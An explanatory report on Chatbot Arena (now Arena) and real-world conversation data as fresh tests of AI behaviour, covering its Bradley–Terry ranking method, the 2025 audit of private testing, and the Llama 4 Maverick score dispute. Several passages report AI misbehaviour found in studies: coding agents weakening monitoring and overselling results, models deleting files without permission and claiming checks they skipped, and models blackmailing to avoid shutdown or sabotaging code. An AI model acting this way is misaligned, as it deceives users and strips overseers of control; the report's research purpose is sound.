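# Crowdsourced arenas and real user conversations as fresh tests of AI behaviour

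## What is a fresh behavioural test, and why would anyone want one?

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes replies to prompts, the text a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Testers usually compare models by giving each one the same prompts and marking the replies. A test that reuses a fixed set of prompts for every model is called a static benchmark.

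A fresh behavioural test uses prompts written after the tested model's training ended, so the model cannot have memorised them. It tests how the model behaves, such as whether it tells the truth, flatters its user, refuses requests it should help with, or ignores an instruction. Fresh prompts are available in large numbers from two sources. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a voting site that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, write prompts for two unnamed models and pick the better reply. Companies that run chatbots also have records of what their users ask every day.

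### How a static benchmark goes stale

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the voting site's methods, lists MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM-8K among the common static benchmarks. These tests consist mostly of multiple-choice questions or problems with one agreed answer. They are popular because they cost little to run and anyone can repeat them.

Researchers put a benchmark's questions online so that others can use them, and people copy the questions into code repositories, papers and forum threads. A developer who then gathers text from the web to train the next model also gathers the questions, often with their answers. The resulting model may answer correctly because it has already seen the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. Filtering the training text only partly solves this, since a paraphrase or translation can contain the answer without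 matching the original words.

A score can also go stale without a leak or any cheating. In the ordinary course of improving a model, a developer runs the benchmark, reads the questions the model got wrong, writes similar training examples and runs the benchmark again. After a few rounds the score has risen, but part of the rise will not carry over to other questions.

Chiang and colleagues list contamination among the defects of static benchmarks, along with saturation (most models score near the top), overfitting and a poor match with what people want from a chatbot. They cite earlier work on contamination rather than measuring it themselves, and they were introducing an alternative, so they had a reason to stress these defects. Still, there is little doubt that contamination can inflate scores. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much it has inflated any particular score, because developers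 seldom publish their training data.

Whether a prompt is fresh is a separate question from how the reply is marked. Programming contests such as Codeforces produce new problems every week, with right and wrong answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval instead use fixed, open-ended questions, and GPT-4 judges the replies in place of a human. Chatbot Arena combines live prompts with human preference, so its prompts have no answer key.

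Freshness also does not last. A prompt typed in March is fresh for a model whose training ended in February, but Chatbot Arena's visitors accept terms that let its organisers publish the data, so a model trained the following year may well have been trained on it. A fresh test therefore needs a constant supply of new material, which is the practical reason for turning to large crowds of people who have their own things to ask.

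### Two supplies of new prompts

Suppose a visitor to Chatbot Arena wants a lease clause explained to a tenant who reads little English. The site's designers wanted varied prompts, so they provided an empty text box and suggested no topics. The visitor types the request, and two unnamed models reply side by side. The visitor can vote for one reply, call a tie, say that both are bad, or keep chatting until they can pick a winner. In each of these comparisons, called battles, the site names the models only after the visitor votes.

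By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The conversations covered more than 100 languages, though 77% were in English, and averaged only 1.3 turns. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for a later release of the site's data, lists 128,287 comparisons among 53 models. The prompts are so fresh that almost none recur from one pair of models to another. This makes it harder to compare models directly. On a static benchmark, an analyst can compare every model's answer to the same question, but in a battle only two models answer the same prompt, so the rest of their relative standing has to be estimated statistically.

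Production traffic, the conversations users have with a deployed model, contains prompts from people who are not testing anything. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, which are models that write and change software on a user's behalf. Among other behaviours, the researchers looked for "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and "overselling", where it makes its work look more successful than it was. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

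Those rates are low, but coding agents now write a good deal of the world's production software, so even a low rate means many incidents. The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because each model worked on a different, non-random subset of the sessions, and one that looks worse may simply have had harder jobs. Chatbot Arena avoids this problem because the site, not the user, draws the two models for each battle. A developer with recorded conversations can also avoid it by having an unreleased model answer them, which is called deployment simulation.

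Crowdsourced arenas and real user conversations have begun to merge as sources of fresh tests. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which models acted as agents. The company reported improvement from one generation of models to the next, but also failures such as models deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks they hadn't.

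### Ability and behaviour

A behavioural test measures what a model does when it could do otherwise, rather than what it is able to do. For example, a model may give the correct safe dose of a medicine in a pharmacology exam but still agree with a user who confidently states the wrong one.

The line between ability and behaviour is not always clear. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, places ordinary errors at one end of a spectrum. A model that accidentally states something false has mostly failed at reliability. Further along are cases in which a model exploits a loophole, conceals information or breaks one instruction to satisfy another. Many everyday faults fall somewhere between. For example, a model that answers confidently when it doesn't know the answer lacks knowledge, which is a matter of ability, and fails to admit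 that it doesn't know, which is a matter of behaviour.

BullshitBench, which Arena described in March 2026, gives models questions with nonsensical premises and records whether they object or play along. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Ability surely explains some of that spread, since a model has to notice nonsense before it can object to it. But a model that has learned to please may also go along with a premise it could have recognised as nonsense.

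The distinction matters because showing a developer the questions affects the two kinds of test differently. If a developer notices that a model fails at algebra and trains it on a lot of algebra, the benchmark score may overstate the gain, but the model has probably got better at algebra too. If a developer finds that a model praises bad poems and trains it to criticise them, the score on the poem test goes up, but it is very little evidence of whether the model flatters users who bring it business plans, medical theories or personal letters. The poems were a sample from a huge range of situations, and after the training they no longer represent that range.

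A good result on a familiar behavioural test is weak evidence that a model behaves well in general, because it shows only that a fix worked where the developer looked. A bad result is still strong evidence of a fault, perhaps stronger than before, because the developer had every chance to fix it.

Research on "agentic misalignment", harmful conduct by models that act on their own, shows how much a known set of tests can miss. In 2025 researchers published experimental scenarios in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then described four more failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Testing those models only for blackmail would not have revealed the sabotage. A clean record on last year's tests therefore offers little reassurance, though these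 findings don't prove that developers had trained only against the published scenarios.

### Four ways a good score can mislead

Fresh prompts address the problem of memorised questions, where a model reproduces an answer from its training text and the tester mistakes this for skill or good conduct.

A model's published score can be inflated even if the model hasn't memorised the test. If a developer tests twenty equally good versions of a model, their scores will differ by chance, and publishing only the highest will overstate how good the model is. Researchers who audited Chatbot Arena in 2025 reported that some developers were testing many unreleased versions there and publishing results selectively.

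A model can also fit one audience. People who visit a voting site don't represent all chatbot users, and many of their prompts are short and in English. A developer who tunes a model to those visitors can earn a higher score that is a poor guide to how well the model helps a lawyer with a long document or someone writing in Tamil.

Lastly, the judge may reward the wrong thing. A voter may prefer the more confident of two replies without being able to check which is true. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by votes, in effect conceding that votes alone leave something out. Using AI judges instead of voters creates other problems. In September 2026 the company reported that AI judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do.

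A model cannot memorise a prompt that does not yet exist, so fresh prompts rule out memorised questions. A good score could still result from luck, a narrow audience or a poor judge, so it is unclear how much the score shows about the model's behaviour.

### From university project to company

Chatbot Arena collected its first votes on 24 April 2023. About a week later, the launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models based on 4,700 votes. First place went to Vicuna-13B, which the organisers had made themselves. They belonged to LMSYS, a research collective that ran the site with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The announcement contrasted the new site, where users would supply the questions, with older tests that drew their questions from academic datasets.

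The project grew quickly, collecting over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4 (LMSYS, 2024). In September 2024 it moved from LMSYS's website to its own, which LMSYS said in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) would give it more independence. The following April, its Berkeley researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena. McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that the site then had one million visitors a month.

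The company raised its first round within weeks, in May 2025. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) relayed a valuation of $600 million that Bloomberg had from unnamed sources. "It's outgrown an academic project," said Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of the founders. In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and later that month it shortened its name to Arena. The most recent round, in October 2026, valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo.Net.

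In June 2026, Arena claimed more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. These are the company's own figures and should be treated with some caution. It reported just over 3 million votes in April 2025, so either voting grew more than twenty-fold in fourteen months or the company now counts more things as votes. The 2026 totals work out to roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because visitors can choose to chat with a single model, which produces no battle to vote on.

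The company's income comes largely from the industry it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million.

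## How does Chatbot Arena turn votes into a ranking?

Chatbot Arena's operators fit a statistical model to millions of votes to give each language model a single number, its Arena score. They then rank the language models by score.

### One battle from start to finish

When the visitor with the lease clause sends her request, the site draws two models to answer it. Arena's current policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one of them to be publicly available, so the other may be an unreleased model running under a codename. At least 20% of all battles must be between two public models.

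She can then click one of four buttons to vote for either reply, a tie or "both are bad". If she asks a follow-up question instead, the same two models keep answering until she votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for her next message, even if she stays in the same chat.

Only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. According to its *FAQ*, Arena also excludes votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves, since someone who knows which reply came from Claude or Gemini may vote for the brand.

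Some anonymous votes never reach the ranking either. Visitors sometimes try to identify the models by asking "What is your name?", and the site uses a language model to find and drop these conversations, which account for fewer than 4% of votes. A second filter limits how many battles count for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates the current form of both filters to July 2025. Two months later, the company added a third filter, which removes votes from people whose voting pattern looks statistically arbitrary.

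### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, estimates every competitor's strength together with the strength of its opponents. Ranking models only by the share of battles they win would overrate those that faced weak opponents.

If two models have Arena scores S₁ and S₂, then

chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S₂ − S₁)/400))

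Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A model that leads by 100 points has a 64% chance, one that leads by 200 has a 76% chance, and one that leads by 400 has a 91% chance, or ten-to-one odds. These predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 points to every score would change none of them. A score of 1270 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

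The formula can also convert a win rate into a score. If a model wins 60% of its battles against an opponent rated 1200, its odds of winning are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Its score is therefore 1200 + 400 × log₁₀(1.5), which is about 1270.

With many models, usually no set of scores matches every result. Suppose models A, B and C have met 100 times in each pairing, and A beat B 60 times, B beat C 60 times, and A beat C 60 times. The first two results would put A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C. But A would then be about 140 points above C and should have won 69 of their battles, when it won only 60.

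The operators resolve such conflicts by maximum likelihood, which means a computer searches for the scores that would have made the actual votes most probable. In this example, those scores put A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. They predict 57 wins for A over B, 57 for B over C and 63 for A over C. None of these predictions exactly matches the votes, but each model's predicted total of wins equals its real total.

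Chatbot Arena used Elo ratings until December 2023, when it switched to the Bradley–Terry model. Under Elo, which is also used in chess, two players' ratings change slightly after every game, and recent games count for more. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most language models do not change between battles. LMSYS explained that the early ratings had varied so much that the organisers were shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders to stabilise the ratings. The order of the votes does not affect a Bradley–Terry fit.

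### How precise is a score?

A model's score rests on a limited number of battles, so part of it is luck. A rough standard error, the typical size of that luck, is

standard error ≈ 173.7 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of battles, p is the share the model wins, and 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. For the model that wins 60% of the time, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 battles and about 6.5 points after 3,000. A 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that on either side, so after 1,000 battles the score of 1270 could plausibly be anything from 1248 to 1292. It takes four times as many battles to halve the error.

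The gaps between neighbouring models are often small, so errors in the scores can change their order. In the leaderboard that LMSYS published in December 2023, the models in third to seventh place had scores of 1118, 1112, 1108, 1105 and 1102. Two of the five had only about 3,000 votes, which gives an error of about 6 points each. The third-placed model was probably better than the seventh, but the order of the models between them was very uncertain. If two models were really 10 points apart, it would take about 4,600 head-to-head battles for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

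The formula somewhat understates the true error because it treats the opponents' scores as known, when they too are estimates. It also ignores ties, which are common. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how visitors' standards have changed, found that 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad".

When the site adopted the Bradley–Terry model, its organisers chose to count a tie as half a win and half a loss, which brings scores closer together. Suppose the model in the example wins 60% of its decisive battles, but 35.7% of all its battles have no winner and count as ties. Its overall win rate drops to 56%, and its score to about 1245. The standard error after 1,000 battles also drops, to about 9 points, because results vary less when some are half-wins. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead proposes a ranking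 model that treats a tie as a separate outcome.

The site's own intervals come from a fuller calculation that estimates all the scores together. Chiang and colleagues tested their version on simulated votes generated from strengths they had chosen, and the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but the simulated voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and real voters may not.

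Since November 2025 the leaderboard has shown this uncertainty as a range of possible ranks. Arena gives each model a raw rank, its place in the list of scores, and a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. For example, if three models have intervals of 1248–1292, 1242–1268 and 1220–1240, the first two overlap, so each could be first or second. The third is below both and can only be third. A model that headlines describe as having "taken first place" has a raw rank of first, but its rank spread may well run from first to fourth.

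### Correcting for who met whom

Chatbot Arena does not show every pair of models equally often. New models have had little time to collect votes, retired models no longer receive any, and the operators may deliberately show some models more than others.

If the Bradley–Terry formula described voters perfectly, how often each pair of models met would affect only the precision of the scores. When the formula fits imperfectly, as with A, B and C, the scores themselves depend on which pairs met most. If A and B had met in 800 battles rather than 100, with A still winning 60%, those battles would have the most influence on the fit. A's lead over B would rise from 47 points to about 66 with no change in voters' preferences.

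Reweighting removes this effect by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs. Each of the 800 battles between A and B would count for one eighth as much as a battle in the other pairings, and A's lead would return to 47 points. Chiang and colleagues included these weights in their 2024 method, and in July 2025 the company introduced what it called an improved scheme. The weights also make the scores more variable, because a few battles in a rare pairing can count for a lot. The company reported wider intervals and more ties in rank as a result.

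Arena reweights votes to correct for how often each pair of models was matched. Arena claims on its policy page that scores therefore "remain unbiased" however the site sets its sampling probabilities, which is true only in a narrow sense. Reweighting does not correct for pairs that were never matched, for who voted, or for differences in the kinds of prompts each model received.

The method for choosing which models to pair has also changed. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described a rule that favoured the pairing that would reduce uncertainty most. They tested it on votes simulated from scores fitted to 213,576 real votes. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, while random selection needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for estimating the scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random selection. Under the current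 policy, public models usually have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience.

Chatbot Arena has not always sampled models evenly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, found that in early 2025 the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the peak for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Reweighting can keep such a difference from biasing the scores, but the model with more battles still gets a narrower confidence interval.

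### What the formula takes for granted

A Bradley–Terry score is reliable only if certain assumptions hold, and Singh and colleagues set these out in their audit. One is that the battles are a fair sample of how each model performs. Publishing only the best of several private versions breaks this assumption. So does a skewed crowd of voters, though less obviously. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, so the scores reflect what those people like.

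The formula also assumes that each model has one strength, whatever the prompt or opponent, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. This assumption lets the site rank two models that have never been compared directly, but it can't be exactly true. One model may be better at code and another at poetry, and a single number averages over both kinds of prompt.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the assumption on 1.8 million votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of model from one generation and 1.12 for models from the same company. The paper's explanation is that near-copies give similar replies, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. A corrected statistical model predicted new votes better, mostly because it handled ties, but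 it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The flaw is therefore minor for a reader who wants to know roughly where a model ranks. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one, because the scores predict a more even split than the votes show.

Giving each model a single strength score also assumes that the model stays the same. In 2023 LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously pooled, and found the March version at 1201 and the June version at 1152. The organisers considered whether the voters had changed or the older version had missed the newer opponents, so they put the March version back on the site. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. A pooled score would have described neither version. A company can still change the model behind its website without telling anyone, so the organisers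 request a specific dated version where they can.

Finally, a chain of opponents must link every model to every other. If two groups of models only ever faced opponents within their own group, the votes couldn't show which group was stronger. Old models can link generations that never faced each other, so the site still counts battles against retired models, which no longer appear on the leaderboard.

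### How the 2024 paper checked the votes

Even a sound formula can't produce a useful ranking from worthless votes, so Chiang and colleagues ran three checks on the prompts and votes they had by early 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo was among the best models available. The results are now old, but the site has relied on them ever since.

The researchers first examined how varied the prompts were. Software converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped prompts with similar numbers. GPT-4-Turbo then labelled each group from ten examples. This produced 600 topics, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. But the enthusiasts who use the site may still ask about these topics in different proportions than nurses or accountants would.

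The researchers next checked whether the prompts could be used to distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. For several topics, they took 30 prompts, collected answers from GPT-4 and from Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, and had GPT-4-Turbo choose the better answer. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. On the Arena scale, those win rates correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 points. The figures are rough, with only 30 prompts per topic, and the judge is closely related to GPT-4. Even so, the difference between topics is far too large to be chance. Some prompts therefore separate models well, and the overall score depends on how many visitors ask for Python games and how many ask for film recommendations.

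The last check compared the crowd's votes with experts' judgments, and it is the most important one for a ranking built on votes. The researchers took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same replies without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

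| Who was compared | GPT-4-Turbo v. Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo v. GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert agreed | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and second expert agreed | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agreed | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. They blamed most of the shortfall in quality on voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

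The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both pairings were lopsided. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in more than 80% of battles, so, ties aside, a rater who picked it every time without reading anything would have agreed with them at least as often as the crowd did in nearly every comparison. The win rates are more informative. Both groups put GPT-4-Turbo clearly ahead, so the crowd got the order right, but it made the gaps too small. Against Llama-2-13b, the crowd's win rate corresponds to a lead of about 255 points and the experts' to between 330 and 370. Careless votes shrink gaps because they push every contest towards 50–50. The check did not cover pairs of excellent models, which matter most at the top of today's leaderboard and differ mainly in details that a hurried visitor may miss.

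The researchers also tried to detect careless voters automatically. They tested their method on 25 users who typed nonsense or kept repeating themselves and 25 who behaved normally. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 bad voters. The researchers also acknowledged a larger gap in the study, which measured how helpful models seemed but overlooked their safety.

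### What has changed since

The basic calculation is still a Bradley–Terry fit. LMArena has published the code as Arena-Rank and releases a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check that the method works as the company claims, but they cannot recompute the current leaderboard from the full data.

The rules for listing a model have become more explicit. A model's score appears only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. Since September 2025, if a model collected those votes under a codename before its release, the site has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

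In May 2026 the company made a larger change and began counting votes from people who had not asked for a battle. Since March it had been showing two anonymous replies partway through 10% of ordinary single-model chats. These votes come from real conversations, with longer and harder prompts and more coding. Visitors can skip the vote, and the site ignores skips, so every battle it counts this way has a winner.

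The interruptions also introduced two biases. Visitors favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to, perhaps because those models continued the conversation more smoothly. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate its effect and remove it from the models' scores. It uses the same technique for style control, which corrects for the look and length of replies.

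These votes probably bring the ranking closer to everyday use, but they also change what it measures. The company planned to add the votes from March to May retrospectively, and warned that this might shift scores slightly. A model's score can therefore change when the site changes which votes it counts, even if the model and its users stay the same.

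## What did the 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena find, and what did the site change?

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Chatbot Arena and accused the site of favouring a few large developers. They reported that Meta, Google and others had tested many unreleased models there and could choose which scores became public. They also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others' and had quietly stopped using most older models. The site's operators disputed much of this in a public reply. They have since changed several rules, but they still let developers keep the scores of private variants to themselves, which was the practice the auditors considered most urgent to change.

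### Where the evidence came from

The audit covers 243 public models from 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that submit models) between January 2024 and April 2025. It draws on about two million battles. Most of these come from data the site had released, and about 90% of the released records show only which two models competed, which one won, and the language and type of the prompt. The organisers had apparently removed battles involving unreleased models before releasing the data, so the two million battles provide almost no evidence about private testing.

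To study private testing, the auditors collected their own, much smaller sample. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that started about 150 battles a day on Chatbot Arena, 5,864 in all. In most battles, the script asked both models "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked which company had trained them. The site's filter drops such conversations, so they should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

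The site showed each model's label after the vote. If a label such as "kronus" or "gremlin" matched no public model, the auditors assigned the model to the company named in its answers about itself. They traced 64 private variants to ten providers this way but could not identify another 14, including "pineapple" and "maxwell".

A chatbot's replies about its own origin are unreliable evidence, because chatbots often repeat names from their training text. Several experimental systems run by the site's own team gave their name as ChatGPT. Two Nvidia variants gave theirs as "Llama Nemotron", because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama models. The auditors caught these cases but may have missed others. They published every codename with the number of replies used to identify it, and invited companies to correct any errors.

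The evidence that 27 of the private variants were Meta's is fairly strong. One of them, "kronus", identified itself as Meta's in 73 replies, and 14 of the 27 did so more than 20 times each. The weakest cases are seven variants labelled "unicorn-engine", which gave only 18 such replies between them. Without those seven, Meta would still have had 20 private variants, twice as many as Google. In their reply to the audit, the operators challenged six of its claims, but not its count of Meta's variants.

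### The auditors were competitors too

Eight of the audit's thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research arm. Cohere sells language models that compete on Chatbot Arena. Another author was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, whose models the audit lists among those the site showed least often.

Singh and colleagues disclose Cohere's interest and explain how it led to the audit. In late 2024 the company submitted its Aya Expanse model and noticed that it was getting few battles. Cohere's researchers wrote to the organisers in November and learned during the exchange that some companies were testing several variants privately. The organisers published a fuller policy in December that promised consistent sampling. The researchers still saw large differences afterwards, along with many unfamiliar codenames, so they began collecting data.

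This history gave them a reason to look for unfairness, and some of the audit's language is heated, such as its description of the leading laboratories' conduct as "a new low for the AI research field". But some of the work was possible only because Cohere was a provider, which had received 43,729 battles involving its own models and could submit private variants to see what happened. Most of the raw counts can also be checked, at least by the site, which knows who submitted each model.

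### How many private variants each company tested

Between January and March 2025, the auditors found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found one each from xAI and Reka, a small startup. Cohere had four, all of which the auditors had submitted for an experiment.

They also collected about 500 battles from a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images, and found another 16 variants from Meta there, for a total of 43.

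The figures probably understate private testing overall, because the auditors saw only a small sample of each day's battles and did not search the site's other specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding. The audit also covered an unusually busy time for Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models in April. A company that launched nothing that spring may have tested just as heavily in the autumn, which the audit would not have recorded.

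It is safer to treat 27 as the number of variants Meta tested over the whole quarter. In some places the auditors write that Meta tested all of them in March, but their sampling data show one, "frost", in use on 17 February.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was much older. A Google Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. The auditors think a company is unlikely to top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but the dates alone do not prove it, because Google may have had two successive versions that were both better than the competition.

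Private variants also give their developers data, because a company that hosts its own model sees every prompt the site sends to that model. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer whose model ran on someone else's computers had to rely on public releases or ask for a sample of up to 20% of that model's battles.

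### Who got the most battles

The audit's most quoted sampling comparison is that the busiest Google and OpenAI models each appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's model reached at most 3.3%. These percentages come from small samples. On 31 January, Google's private variant "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the script collected. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 on 28 February, and Reka's model in 5 of 151 on 9 March.

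With samples of this size, the true rate could have been from about 27% to 42% for "enigma" and from about 1% to 8% for Reka. The gap is therefore real, but "ten times as often" is only a rough estimate.

The comparison also favours the auditors' case because it uses the highest rate that any of each company's models reached on any day. OpenAI had nine public models in the sample and Reka had a single private variant, so OpenAI had many more chances to record an unusually high day. GPT-4.5's peak also came one day after the date in its name, when the site was giving new models extra battles so that their scores would settle quickly. Even equal sampling would give each model a small share. Every battle has two models, so if 60 models were sampled equally, each would appear in about 3.3% of battles, which is the rate recorded for Reka.

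The totals over a longer period are more reliable. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions, received 29.7%, and the 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%. The remaining 119 models, all proprietary, received 61.4%. On average, a proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as an open one, a much smaller gap than between the daily peaks.

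Private testing can also leave public models with fewer battles. The site gave new models extra battles, and every private variant was new. The current rules require only one battle in five to be between two public models, so private variants could still appear in up to 80% of battles.

### How many models the site had retired

Chatbot Arena cannot keep every old model in use, because companies shut models down and each extra model leaves fewer votes for the rest. In spring 2025 the site's published code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, and called these "silently deprecated".

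The audit counted a model as inactive if it averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. This applied to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones. Applied to the number of models in each group, those percentages add up to 205, so that figure seems to include models that the site had officially retired. The audit's separate breakdown implies that about 167 models were inactive without being listed as retired, which is still more than three times the number on the official list.

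The difference between proprietary and open models is modest, and the age or quality of the models could explain it. The auditors' stronger complaint was that the rule for retiring models was unclear. The site could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered something better at the same price or less. Outsiders could not tell whether one condition was enough, or which price counted when many models were free to use on the site.

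Retiring a model can change the scores of the models that remain. In one simulation, the auditors gave four models different strengths on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first thousand battles mostly used the first task, and the next thousand mostly used the second. The final order of the four models changed when D was retired halfway through, because D's score then came mostly from the task it was bad at and left out its later wins, while B's score still included its early wins over D.

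The effect is real, but the auditors chose large differences between the tasks to make it visible. They also simulated what would happen if retiring models split the rest into groups that were never compared with each other. They warned that this could make the site's ranking less reliable, but did not show that it had.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a misleading score became public about three weeks before the audit. In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's launch text, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4* on his software blog, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This was a different model from the one people could download. Its score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

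In an 8 April response quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators called the ranked model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, promised to add the downloadable version to the site and said they would tighten their policies.

By 12 April the downloadable Maverick was ranked separately, in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had nearly the same score, according to the article, so a drop of 30 places may sound worse than it was. Still, a developer who chose Maverick because it was ranked second would have downloaded a model that voters liked considerably less.

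The label for Meta's model on the site included the word "Experimental", but the leaderboard didn't warn that the score belonged to a model nobody could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically banned customised versions. When The Verge asked, Meta said it experimented with all kinds of variants.

Nine months later, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun strongly criticised Meta's AI operation in the same interview, so a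 grievance may have influenced his account. But it fits what was already known about Maverick, and it suggests that Meta's choice of model was deliberate.

The Maverick case involves two problems. Meta customised a model for the people who vote on Chatbot Arena, and it advertised that model's score when it released a different one. A rule that the ranked model must be the released one would fix only the second problem. A company could still customise a model for voters and release it, or test 27 variants and release the one with the best score.

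### Was private testing secret?

Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy". Arena replied that its rules for evaluating unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024.

A mid-2025 revision of those rules survives as LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which describes how the site tests unreleased models. The site adds a model under an anonymous label and collects votes until the rating settles or the provider withdraws the model. It then sends the provider the result privately and removes the model.

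That version also allows every provider to test multiple variants, but the sentence allowing this was probably new. In its reply to the audit, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" the permission, which suggests that the existing policy did not. The record therefore supports part of each side's claim. Anyone who read the policy before the audit could learn that anonymous tests took place, but could not easily learn that a company might run dozens of them at once. The leaderboard did not show which companies had done so.

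The operators also wrote that they had always published results only for publicly available models. The Maverick case contradicts this, because for several days that April the public could not download the second-place model. Either the operators did not check, or they accepted Meta's description.

### Did every company have the same access?

Arena replied that any provider could submit as many private variants as it liked if the site had room, and that larger companies submitted more because they made more models. It also said that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

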